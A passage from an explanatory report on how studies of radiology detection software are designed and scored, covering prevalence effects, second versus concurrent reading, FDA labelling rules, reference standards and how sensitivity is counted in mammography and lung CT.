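A change of threshold alone doesn't seem to explain why the laboratory readers missed fewer cancers. In the two-bell-curve model used earlier for the Italian study, the peaks for the clinic's readings are 1.37 standard deviations apart. At a 27% false alarm rate, readers with that ability would miss about 23% of the cancers, almost twice the laboratory readers' rate. Something else about the laboratory may have improved their performance, such as the single sitting or the knowledge that they were in a study. But the estimate is rough, because only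 one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate there is based on 15 of 50 cancers.

This is hard to reconcile with the results from Gur and colleagues. Both studies compared a clinic with a laboratory, and neither varied prevalence, the share of cases with disease, on its own. Gallas and colleagues, most of them FDA scientists, did. They used mammograms of women with dense breasts from DMIST in five laboratory studies, each with 20 radiologists. In three of the studies, the mix of healthy women resembled that of a screening population. The results of those three for digital mammograms appear below with those from DMIST itself.

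| Setting | Share of women with cancer | ROC area | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST, in clinics | 0.8% | 0.78 | 57% | 91% |
| Laboratory, lowest prevalence | 10.6% | 0.70 | 68% | 61% |
| Laboratory, medium prevalence | 26.6% | 0.72 | 72% | 59% |
| Laboratory, highest prevalence | 45.6% | 0.71 | 75% | 53% |

As cancer became more common in the laboratory readings, radiologists recalled more women both with and without cancer, but the ROC area hardly changed, which supports the FDA's preference for an ROC measure in enriched studies. Recall rates differed much more between the clinic and the laboratory than from one laboratory prevalence to the next. Even at the lowest laboratory prevalence, radiologists recalled 39% of the healthy women, compared with 9% in the trial. In the laboratory, they had no earlier mammograms or patient histories, and the researchers suggest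 they may also have been less vigilant because no patient depended on them.

An earlier experiment helps explain why the ROC area can stay the same while readers' decisions change. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, found that readers' average confidence ratings shifted with prevalence by nearly the same amount for cases with and without an abnormality. Shifting all the ratings by the same amount leaves the ROC area unchanged. But the ratings rose as abnormalities became rarer, the opposite of what one would expect from readers who recall more women when cancer is common.

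Research described in Health Imaging's *Radiology* found no evidence that expecting a certain prevalence affects how well expert radiologists interpret images. Willis (2012) examined junior doctors' readings of X-rays and found that sensitivity and specificity may both change with prevalence, most plausibly because the doctors adjusted their thresholds in response to previous test results. Experts may be less affected by prevalence than beginners.

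### When a shared bias cancels out

Researchers can reasonably defend the use of enriched test sets. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the Italian study, accepts that readers behave differently under test but argues that a comparison may still be valid because the same bias affects reading with and without software. If the laboratory setting adds 10 percentage points to sensitivity both with and without software, the difference between the two is still correct.

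This works only if the laboratory changes performance by the same amount in both conditions. The amounts may differ even when the software helps readers equally in the clinic and the laboratory. Suppose software moves the peaks of the two bell curves from 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations apart. For readers who recall 10% of healthy women, sensitivity rises from 58.6% to 66.2%, a gain of 7.6 points. For readers who recall 40%, it rises from 89.4% to 92.6%, a gain of 3.2 points. Gallas and colleagues found that recall rates in the clinic and the laboratory differed by about as much as these two, so a laboratory study could understate a real benefit in sensitivity. The ROC area avoids this problem.

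As the Italian researchers pointed out, the laboratory may also understate the benefit by making unaided readers unusually alert. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues measured, software that marked 80% of cancers, regardless of which ones the readers missed, could add at most 24 percentage points of sensitivity in the clinic but fewer than 10 in the laboratory. However, radiologists in their study missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic even though the images had CAD overlays. The study had no arm without CAD, so it can't show whether the software helped, but the software evidently didn't remove the difference between the two settings.

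Other influences make software look better in a laboratory. Readers have more reason to heed prompts in an enriched set, and supervision ensures they finish the unaided reading first. Both affect only the aided condition, so adjusting the unaided results would not reveal them.

Difficult cases can also inflate the benefit, because the software has more misses to correct. All the cancers in the Italian test set were interval cancers. In the local screening programme, interval cancers made up about a quarter of all cancers, and around 62% of these left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. After allowing for both figures, the researchers estimated that CAD would raise the programme's sensitivity by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points in their test.

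The DMIST mammograms allow a direct check of whether a comparison holds in both the clinic and the laboratory, although the comparison is between types of image rather than software. In the trial, digital mammography was clearly better than film for women with dense breasts, with an ROC area of 0.78 compared with 0.68. Gallas and colleagues designed each of their five laboratory studies to have an 86% chance of detecting a difference that large. Film had a slightly higher ROC area in all five, by 0.005 to 0.047, but no difference met the researchers' threshold for significance.

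The trial and the laboratory studies gave different results for the same women, but the laboratory setting may not be the cause. The laboratory researchers no longer had the software that first processed the digital images, and they hadn't calibrated the monitors. Both problems would have made the digital images worse without affecting the films. The trial, unlike the laboratory studies, also pooled scores from different readers, which can bias the ROC area downward. The result is still a warning for any laboratory comparison, because researchers who expect their shortcuts to affect both arms equally can easily overlook a flaw that affects only one.

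### Two mammography studies with different results

The Italian study found a large effect of CAD, while a later one using DMIST mammograms found almost none. The difference is partly due to how the Italian researchers counted recalls. The 19 radiologists first read the mammograms without CAD, then again one or two weeks later with printouts of the software's marks. If a radiologist had recalled a case the first time, the researchers counted it as recalled with CAD as well, whatever the radiologist decided at the second reading. They counted a new recall only if the software had marked the case. They did this because the manufacturer intended CAD only to add recalls, not to cancel them.

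The rule matters because the radiologists didn't behave as the manufacturer intended. The software left 16 of the 31 cancers unmarked. Radiologists reading alone reported a suspicion of cancer in 77 of their 304 readings of those 16, but in only 31 readings when they had the printouts. In the probability model's terms, the miss rate on unmarked cancers rose from about 75% to about 90%.

Most of the reported gain depends on this rule. The researchers credited CAD with 248 detections in 589 readings of cancers, compared with 190 (32.2%) for unaided reading. Of the 248, 77 were on unmarked cancers and 171 were on marked ones. Replacing the 77 with the 31 suspicions radiologists reported when they had the printouts lowers the total to 202, or 34.3%, assuming the paper counts suspicions and detections in the same way. The 34.3% is a maximum, because the 171 may include marked cancers that a radiologist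 recalled the first time and passed the second.

The rule also meant that recalls of healthy women could rise but not fall. The software had marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, so most new suspicions about these cases at the second reading counted against the software. Because readers are inconsistent, a second reading without software would also have added some detected cancers and some false alarms under similar rules. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the radiologists barely improved at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women.

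The design would not meet the FDA's current advice in other ways. The gap between sessions was shorter than four weeks, and the unaided reading always came first. The statistical test treated 589 readings of 31 cancers as independent observations, so its significant result is weak evidence that the gain would appear with 31 different cancers.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, tested two commercial systems on digital mammograms from DMIST. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with and without one system, and 15 radiologists read a different 300 with and without the other. Half of the cases in each set were cancers. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that CAD had no significant effect on the radiologists' performance. The radiologists missed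 enough cancers without CAD to leave room for improvement, but few detected more with it.

Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD* is more favourable and points to some improvement on closer inspection. CAD may well have had a small benefit, since a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. But a large benefit would have required radiologists to act on the prompts, and Health Imaging reported that they rarely changed a decision after adding CAD.

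Differences in cases and software may explain some of the contrast between the two studies. The Italian radiologists read cancers that screening had already missed, so there was more for a second look to find. The result from Cole and colleagues is harder to explain by the choice of cases. Half of their cases were cancers, so the prompts deserved much more attention than they would in screening, yet the radiologists seldom acted on them.

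## Second, concurrent and first reading: reader studies and written instructions

A comparison of reading with and without software can't show how much of the effect depends on when the prompts appear. To find out, researchers need to keep the readers, cases and software the same and change only the reading scenario. Few studies do this. Their results only partly support the usual expectation that concurrent reading saves time while second reading finds more disease.

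### Where the time goes

With second-reader software, a radiologist goes through each scan twice. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this double work may explain why radiologists have been reluctant to use it for lung CT scans. In concurrent reading, the radiologist starts with the software's marks, accepts or rejects each one, then searches the scan for anything the software missed.

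Suppose an unaided search takes three minutes and the software places four prompts, each of which takes ten seconds to check. Second reading then takes three minutes and 40 seconds. Concurrent reading takes just as long if the radiologist searches as thoroughly as before. Concurrent reading is faster than unaided reading only if the radiologist spends over 40 seconds less on the search.

Some of that cut may be harmless. The radiologist doesn't need to examine a marked spot twice, and software that measures and records a nodule saves clerical work. Any further time saved shortens the unprompted search, which is the only step that can find disease the software hasn't marked. In the probability model, a shorter search could raise *b′*, the miss rate on unmarked cancers.

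### An experiment with simulated masses

One experiment compared unaided, second and concurrent reading. The researchers added simulated masses at random places in 100 normal mammograms, making one set with faint masses and another with clearer ones. Seven readers examined every image in all three ways, marking suspicious places and scoring how likely each was to be a mass. The table includes only marks that scored above 50 out of 100.

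| Reading condition | Sensitivity, faint masses | False findings per image | Sensitivity, clearer masses | False findings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 42.2% | 0.43 | 75.3% | 0.16 |
| Second reading | 54.0% | 0.56 | 78.9% | 0.22 |
| Concurrent reading | 59.4% | 0.50 | 79.7% | 0.26 |
| Software alone | 73.5% | 1.49 | 70.9% | 1.34 |

The type of mass mattered much more than the reading scenario. Software added 12 to 17 percentage points of sensitivity for faint masses but only about 4 points for clearer ones. The researchers attributed this to readers alone finding far fewer of the faint masses than the software did, so it could help more with those. If the readers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, prompts could have added up to about 42 points for faint masses and 18 for clearer ones. The actual gains were less than half of that in either reading scenario.

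Concurrent reading did not reduce sensitivity here. It was 5 points more sensitive than second reading for faint masses (95% confidence interval 1 to 10) and 1 point more sensitive for clearer masses (−3 to 5). The two methods did not differ significantly for either type of mass on an overall measure that also accounts for false findings.

The advantage for faint masses also depends on the cut-off score. When marks of any score count, readers found 71.0% of the faint masses in second reading and 70.3% in concurrent reading. For clearer masses, the figures were 88.7% and 86.4%. Readers also marked slightly fewer places per image in concurrent reading, which is consistent with slightly less searching, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

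The results also imply an upper limit on sensitivity in first reading, in which the radiologist checks only what the software has marked. A first reader could find at most 70.9% of the clearer masses, fewer than the readers found without software. For faint masses, the limit is higher than unaided performance, but reaching it would mean accepting every correct mark. The readers in this experiment must have dismissed or doubted many correct marks, because even in concurrent reading their sensitivity was 14 points below the software's.

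Real cancers don't appear in random places, and they often disturb the tissue around them, so the exact percentages may not apply to patients.

### Lung nodules on CT

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven reader studies, with 805 patients, of software that marks lung nodules on CT. The studies were published between 2010 and 2022, so they provide little evidence about the newest software.

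| | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting sensitivity | 5 | 3 |
| Sensitivity without software | 21% to just over 73% | 64% to 72% |
| Sensitivity with software | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |
| Change in reading time per scan (95% confidence interval) | 78 seconds longer (58 shorter to 213 longer) | 11 seconds shorter (499 shorter to 476 longer) |

The two columns come mostly from different studies, with different readers and nodules, so the table can't show which scenario is more sensitive. Only one of the seven studies reported sensitivity for both. Singh and colleagues pooled the three studies with enough data and found that software raised sensitivity by 14 percentage points (interval 11 to 18), but this result doesn't compare the two scenarios. They warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because the same readers read the same scans with and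 without software and the published studies did not give the data needed to account for that.

The reading times point in the expected direction, but the evidence is very weak. The estimate for concurrent reading comes from two studies, and its interval includes a saving of more than eight minutes per scan. Unaided readings took only about two to four minutes in most of the studies, so a saving that large is impossible. The estimate for second reading comes from three studies and is also compatible with no change.

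False positives rose with software in four of the five studies that reported them, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan, and fell slightly in the fifth. Some of the extra true findings may not matter much. Singh and colleagues note that screening guidelines now concentrate on nodules larger than 6 mm because smaller ones are very rarely malignant. Software helped with small and medium-sized nodules, by roughly 16 and 14 points respectively, but the studies used different size cutoffs.

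Nair and colleagues tested concurrent reading in a live screening trial, with trained radiographers in place of software. A radiographer marked the nodules on each scan, and a radiologist then accepted, corrected or deleted the marks before searching for others. Four radiologists read this way for about two months and unaided for about two months, covering 369 scans in total.

On average, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% with the radiographers' marks, and their reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. False positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The averages hide large differences between the four:

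| Radiologist | Change in sensitivity | Change in false positives per scan | Change in reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +11.5 points | +0.06 | −3.8 minutes |
| B | +18.4 points | +0.91 | −2.6 minutes |
| C | +22.3 points | +0.15 | −0.1 minutes |
| D | +0.9 points | −0.06 | −1.3 minutes |

Radiologists A and B found more nodules in less time, so faster reading isn't necessarily worse. But the recorded times included entering the results in a database, and radiologists could keep the radiographer's entry instead of making their own. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from less data entry. The times also exclude the radiographers' own work.

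The trial has two other limits as evidence about software. It had no second-reading arm, so it compared concurrent reading only with unaided reading. The radiographers' marks were also unusually good. The radiologists rejected no more than 20% of any radiographer's findings, whereas most software prompts in breast screening are false.

### Software that answers only when asked

In both second and concurrent reading, the reader sees every prompt, including the false ones. A research group in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, built a workstation that shows a prompt only if the reader asks about that spot. The reasoning, explained in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, is that radiologists often see a cancer but misjudge it, so a mark that merely points to it may not help. A second opinion on the places they already find suspicious may help more.

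The reader clicks on a place in the mammogram. If the software has marked it, an outline and a score appear. If not, nothing appears. The outline's colour ranges from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. The reader can't display all the marks at once.

Nine readers, four of them screening radiologists, read 120 cases with and without this system, in separate sessions. In 40 of the cases, screening had missed a malignant mass that was visible in retrospect. At thresholds where readers would recall no more than 10% of healthy women, average sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with the system, which was statistically significant. Reading time barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case.

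Most of the gain came from the five readers who weren't radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse. The researchers calculated that using a formula to combine each reader's own scores with the software's, at the places the reader had reported, would have raised the radiologists' sensitivity to 32.7%. This suggests that the radiologists gave the software's opinion too little weight, although four radiologists are too few to be sure.

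With this display, readers avoided about half of the false prompts. On average, they never opened 274 of the software's 546 false marks across the 120 cases. Use varied widely, with one reader opening 500 of the 587 marks, true and false, and another only 196. The drawback was small in this test. Of the 41 true marks, readers on average neither opened nor reported five, and an ordinary prompt might have corrected these oversights.

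Screening radiologists might use the display differently. The readers in the test knew roughly how many cases were abnormal, and the researchers asked them to mark at least one finding in every case that wasn't obviously normal, so they had many reasons to click. In screening, where nearly every mammogram is normal, radiologists would probably click on far fewer places. They would see fewer false prompts, but the software would also have fewer chances to flag a cancer.

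The experiment compared the query display with unaided reading, not with ordinary prompts. The researchers mention a similar earlier experiment in which ordinary prompts did not significantly improve the performance of readers with little training. The query display therefore looks promising, but a direct comparison would need to test both methods with the same readers and cases.

With this kind of display, a radiologist who clicks on a doubtful density and gets no result may also take that as a reason to dismiss it. Readers using ordinary second-reader software are usually told never to dismiss a finding because the software didn't mark it. The query display lets readers lower their suspicion as well as raise it, but the software had failed to mark seven of the 40 cancers.

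A doctor can also consult a language model before or after making a diagnosis. Consulting it afterwards leaves a record of the doctor's own view to compare with the model's. Consulting it first may bring up a diagnosis the doctor wouldn't have considered, but it may also steer the whole assessment, because the model offers a diagnosis rather than a location to check. Results from image prompts can't establish which order is better for that kind of advice.

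### What US rules require of the instructions

The US regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 covers software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) created it and moved these devices from the strictest regulatory class to the middle one. Companies no longer need full premarket approval, but they must show that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population "when used in accordance with the instructions for use". The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists the same requirement for software that helps with diagnosis.

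The rule doesn't specify whether the radiologist or the software should go first. When a commenter asked about software that shows its marks during the normal review, the FDA replied that the rule would probably cover it. The company chooses the reading order, describes it in the label and supplies evidence for it. However, the rule excludes first reading, because it defines these devices as not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review.

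The label must include a detailed description of:

- the intended reading protocol;
- the intended users, and training that covers the reading protocol;
- the patients and imaging equipment the device is meant for;
- situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations;
- the performance tests, with results for relevant subgroups.

A hospital should therefore be able to look up the order in which radiologists are meant to read and check whether the tests used the same order.

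The rule allows evidence of improvement to come from standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable", so a new reader study isn't always needed. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), the FDA's proposal for the rule, explained that comparing a new device with an existing one on the same dataset may be enough.

CT software for colon polyps and lung nodules falls under a different regulation, 21 CFR 892.2050. The FDA suggests that these products carry a warning that users shouldn't rely solely on the software's output and should review the entire dataset systematically. It recommends that training include normal cases, typical examples of the software's hits, false alarms and misses, and known limitations, such as an inability to mark calcified nodules. It also recommends that training help clinicians identify suitable reading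 scenarios, which seems to leave some of the choice to them.

Some instructions govern what a radiologist may do after seeing the software's prompts. In the Italian mammography study, for example, the manufacturer's rule was that the software should add recalls but never cancel them. The FDA asks companies that use such rules in a reader study to justify them in terms of clinical practice. If radiologists follow the rule only during the study, clinics may not see the same benefit.

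### Departures from the instructions

In its 2018 proposal, the FDA expected that some radiologists wouldn't follow the reading protocol, and listed this as a form of misuse that "may lead to lower sensitivity". Its remedy was labelling and training. The rule doesn't require the software to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded an unaided opinion.

One commenter asked for more, including periodic retraining of clinicians and data on performance after sale. The FDA declined both requests, though it kept its general power to order surveillance of a device. It said that in nearly 20 years of experience with these products, it had seen no sign that studies after sale were needed. It had received no reports of problems with the products in the previous ten years.

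A lack of reports is weak evidence that radiologists follow the protocol. If a radiologist opens the prompts early and misses an unmarked cancer, few people would think to report a problem with the device, because the software worked as designed. The cancer may be found a year or two later, and reviewers may not know in what order the radiologist read the case.

There is little direct evidence of how often clinicians look at prompts early or skip the full unaided reading, and neither of the FDA's orders gives a figure. The Italian study offers indirect evidence. Its radiologists reported fewer suspicions on unmarked cancers once they had the software's printouts, contrary to the manufacturer's intention. They did so while researchers recorded their answers, so the same thing could easily happen in a clinic, though the study can't show how often it does.

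Radiologists also have a reason to take shortcuts. Singh and colleagues' central estimate is that second reading adds 78 seconds per CT scan, which would add 39 minutes to a list of 30 scans. A busy radiologist could save that time by opening the prompts at the start, glancing at the scan before opening them, or not using the software at all. These shortcuts would affect patients differently, and a hospital that knows only that it has bought the software can't tell which ones its radiologists take.

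### Using a second-reader tool from the start

If a company tests its software as a second reader and a hospital then uses it concurrently, some of the test results still apply, but the main result does not.

| Result from the original tests | Does it apply to concurrent use? |
|---|---|
| The software's own sensitivity and number of false prompts | Yes, with the same software settings and similar patients and images |
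| Readers' accuracy without the software | Yes, as a baseline for similar readers and cases |
| Readers' accuracy with the software | No, because they had completed an unaided reading first |
| Reading time with the software | No, because the steps have changed |
| The finding that the software improves reader performance | Only for the reading order in the instructions |

In the invented example from the probability model, second reading raised sensitivity from 80% to 84%, and the radiologists missed 80 of the 200 cancers that the software left unmarked. If they switched to concurrent reading and searched less thoroughly, they might miss 100 of those 200 instead. Sensitivity would then fall to 82%, and half of the benefit would be lost, even though the software marked the same cancers.

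The hospital might not notice for some time, because its readings would be quicker and its recall rate might even improve. In the British trial, radiologists recalled fewer healthy women when the software had placed no marks. A second-reader study in which prompts can only add recalls can't measure that benefit, so its results could underestimate specificity in concurrent use while overestimating sensitivity.

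Concurrent use could also work as well as second reading. The experiment with simulated masses found no loss of sensitivity, which a hospital could reasonably find encouraging. But it tested seven readers on artificial masses with one piece of software, so it can't replace a test of the product itself. A company that wanted to add concurrent reading to its label would normally run a crossover study in which readers see the prompts from the start.

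A standalone comparison would not fill the gap, because it tests the software without a reader and gives the same result whether radiologists later open the prompts first, last or not at all. The FDA may accept one in place of a new reader study when a company updates its own software, if the new version performs better, for example by marking more disease without adding false prompts, and places its marks in similar locations. It warns that this may not be adequate when the indications for use change.

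## How test cases are labelled as diseased or healthy

In a reader study, researchers score each answer against a reference standard, the procedure they use to decide which cases count as diseased. Any mistake in the reference standard carries over into the results. If a radiologist spots a small cancer in a case labelled healthy, the researchers count it as a false alarm, and they count software that misses the cancer as correct.

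### What each method can miss

The FDA accepts several kinds of reference standard but recommends that companies explain their choice. Each kind has gaps.

| Method | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|
| Biopsy | Disease in people whom nobody suspected, or in tissue that the needle missed |
| Follow-up | Disease in people who leave the programme; it also can't show whether a later cancer was already visible |
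| Linkage to a cancer registry | Cancers that nobody reported to that registry, and the exact place of the cancer on the image |
| Another test, such as MRI | Disease that the other test also misses |
| Expert panel | Disease that leaves no visible sign on the image |

Breast screening studies usually combine labelling methods. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) used pathology reports to confirm cancers and a normal follow-up at three years to confirm healthy breasts. Experts then outlined each cancer on the mammogram, using the biopsy location as a guide.

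Even labels based on tissue samples depend on judgement. *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (2020) compared two sets of labels for dividing cells on the same tumour slides and found considerable variability. Picking out dividing cells is harder than deciding whether a sample contains cancer, so biopsy diagnoses probably vary less.

### Expert panels

For many findings on chest X-rays, no biopsy or later diagnosis confirms whether the finding was there, so researchers ask experts instead. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three. A panel's majority vote was more reproducible than a single radiologist's opinion for all six findings, and discussion made the labels for some findings more reproducible still. But a reproducible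 label can still be wrong if all the radiologists overlook the same thing.

The FDA asks companies to describe how they combined the experts' opinions and, where appropriate, to widen their confidence intervals to reflect disagreement. It also says the clinicians who label the cases should not be readers in the study. A radiologist who did both and tended to dismiss a certain kind of faint nodule would dismiss it both times, and the study would count the mistake as a correct answer.

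An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much the choice of labels can matter. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 images for osteoarthritis with and without AI software, in a crossover design with 28 days between sessions. In the session with AI, students gave their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, as in second-reader use. The images came from a public repository that labelled half of them as diseased. The software was trained on other images and labels from the same repository, and the researchers chose the 50 images so that its diagnosis matched the repository's label on 35.

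One radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the repository's labels or the software's output. After discussion, they placed 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.

The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. When the same answers were scored against the panel's labels, with the doubtful images left out, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The table gives the odds ratio for each set of labels. A value above 1 means students were right more often with AI.

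| Labels | Images scored | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository, without the panel's doubtful images | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel, without its doubtful images | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, counting doubtful images as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, counting doubtful images as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

We can infer little about the students from the rise in accuracy from about 60% to about 80%. Leaving out the doubtful images removed many of the hard ones, and calling all 27 remaining images diseased would have scored 77.8%. The two sets of labels give nearly the same odds ratio on those 27 images, so the smaller benefit there comes more from dropping images than from relabelling them. The last two rows show the effect of relabelling alone, because they keep all 50 images, and the benefit is not significant in either.

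Seeing the software's output raised students' accuracy, judged by the repository's labels, by 7.7 percentage points on the doubtful images and by 2.5 points on the others. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from students moving towards the repository's answer on images that the panel thought had no clear answer. The panel may not have been closer to the truth than the repository, however, as its members' first grades agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Baltay and colleagues claim only that the result changed depending on which of two expert reference standards was used.

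### Labels made with AI help

Labelling thousands of images is slow, so researchers sometimes let software propose the labels and ask experts to correct them. If the experts accept labels they should have corrected, the reference standard becomes more like the software's own output, and the software scores better against it.

*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) measured how often experts left labelling errors uncorrected. Ten pathology experts marked dividing cells on images of dog tumours, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, by correcting labels they believed a computer had generated. The researchers had removed a fifth of the true labels and added the same number of false ones. The ranges below cover cells of different difficulty.

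| | Unaided | Correcting proposed labels |
|---|---|---|
| False cells that experts marked or left in place | 14–26% | 71–84% |
| Real cells, absent from the proposals, that experts marked | 26–66% | 18–41% |

The experts' overall agreement with the original labels still rose from 0.43 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. But most of the proposals were the original labels, so an expert who accepted every proposal would also have agreed with most of the original labels. If the proposals had been worse, the same habit of accepting them could have made the experts' labels worse.

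*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how a model's score changes when the people labelling the test cases have seen its suggestions. Online workers sorted quotations from community discussions by theme, some after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so suggestions might influence medical experts less.

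Researchers can check for this effect by having experts label some of the cases without suggestions. *Digital Registrar* describes such a check on software that extracts facts from pathology reports. Pathologists labelled 893 reports with a language model's suggestions and 196 of the same reports without them. Agreement differed between the two conditions by an average of only 0.015 on the kappa scale, and the researchers concluded that the suggestions had not systematically swayed the pathologists. Extracting a fact from a written report leaves less room for opinion than judging a faint shape on an image, so a study of images needs its own check.

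### Healthy-looking cases that nobody checks

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal. If researchers include only the people whose disease status they have confirmed, their estimates can be wrong, an error called verification bias. Their estimates can also be wrong if they instead assume that everyone else is healthy.

*Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* found that few women whom the software rated as low-risk had a confirmed cancer. But biopsies came mainly from women whom doctors had referred for further tests, and some low-risk women lacked long-term follow-up, so cancers in the low-risk group may have gone undetected.

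Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, compared software with radiologists' original reports on 3,316 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers accepted the answer when the software and the report agreed, and re-examined only the 95 scans on which they disagreed. Sensitivity was 96.8% for the software and 91.6% for the radiologists.

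Nobody looked again at the 2,588 scans that both the radiologists and the software had called negative, so a clot that both missed could not enter the count. The radiologists had therefore found every counted clot that the software missed, which sets *b*, the reader's miss rate on disease that the tool leaves unmarked, to zero in the probability model. For the same reason, the radiologists and software together appear to find every clot.

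Readers in the British mammography trial missed 57% of unmarked cancers when they worked alone. If the radiologists had missed unmarked clots at that rate, the 2,588 would include about 30 more patients with clots. Sensitivity would then be about 93% for the software and 88% for the radiologists. The gap would hardly change, which supports the researchers' argument that shared misses don't affect the comparison. The absolute figures, and any estimate of what the two would miss together, are less certain.

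The reviewers of the 95 disputed scans could also see the radiologist's report and the software's output. Either could have influenced them, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

### When a prompt counts as a hit

Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a mark made by the software counts as finding the disease. They may require the mark's centre to fall inside the experts' outline, accept any overlap, or ignore location and check only whether the software flagged the right patient. The FDA recommends fixing this rule in advance, as with a study's endpoints.

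A generous distance limit counts some false prompts as hits. Suppose a breast covers 150 square centimetres on an image and the software places two prompts at random. If a prompt must land within 1 cm of the cancer's centre to count as a hit, at least one will do so about 4% of the time. With a 3 cm limit, this rises to about 34%. A near miss can still be useful if it leads the radiologist to look at the surrounding tissue, but a test of the software alone can't show whether that happens.

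Ignoring location can greatly increase the number of detections counted for cancers that are hard to see. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 screening examinations that preceded an interval cancer. The software marked the right place in 16 of them and only a wrong place in 11. A rule that ignored location would credit it with 27 detections instead of 16. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, 10 of 18 examinations before an interval cancer received an intermediate or elevated score, but the software marked the cancer in only three.

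A looser rule that ignores location doesn't always favour the software. In the test by Taib and colleagues, which the software's maker funded, requiring the right location lowered the software's sensitivity from 88.7% to 87.5% and the average human reader's from 87.5% to 83.2%. Most of the cancers that the software or the readers correctly recalled in that test were also correctly located.

### The denominator problem

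The denominator of sensitivity is the number of cancers present, which is hard to establish because it includes cancers that nobody has found yet.

Suppose 100 women in a screening round have cancer. A radiologist finds 70 cancers alone and another 10 after seeing the software's prompts, but does not find the remaining 20. Of those 20, 12 cause symptoms before the next screen and 8 are found at that screen.

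| Cancers counted | Radiologist alone | With software | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the radiologist found, with or without software | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 12.5 points |
| Those and the interval cancers | 70 of 92 (76.1%) | 80 of 92 (87.0%) | 10.9 points |
| All 100 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 points |

Without follow-up, both sensitivities are too high and the gain looks somewhat larger than it is. The ratio of 80 detections to 70 is the same in every row, so a study without follow-up can still report how many more cancers the radiologist found with the software.

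The error can go in the opposite direction when the software arm and the control arm have different patients. *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Levman, 2013) describes a clinic that finds 800 cancers a year at screening, while another 200 women are diagnosed with cancer after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. The clinic then installs CAD, which finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited until a later screening round. Measured sensitivity rises by only 1.8 points, to 81.8% (900 of 1,100), although the clinic finds 12.5% more cancers.

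The comparison is unfair because the year without CAD also had 100 such cancers, and nobody counted them as missed. Including them lowers that year's sensitivity to 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the gain becomes 9.1 points.

Levman found seven studies that compared separate groups of women. Two did not use sensitivity, and in three others a second human reader in the control arm would have found many of the cancers at issue. The problem could substantially affect the results of the remaining two, which were large US studies of routine practice. Levman concludes that CAD was helping, but the argument doesn't establish this, because the example assumes that CAD finds 100 extra cancers. If it finds none, sensitivity is 80% in both years and there is nothing to correct.

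### Interval cancers and the cost of waiting

Follow-up allows many of the missed cancers to be counted. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed 45,602 British women for 39 months. They used past mammograms and new arbitration decisions to compare the usual two readers with one reader plus AI as an independent second reader.

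| Cancers counted | Number | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screen | 235 | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 48.0% | 49.2% |

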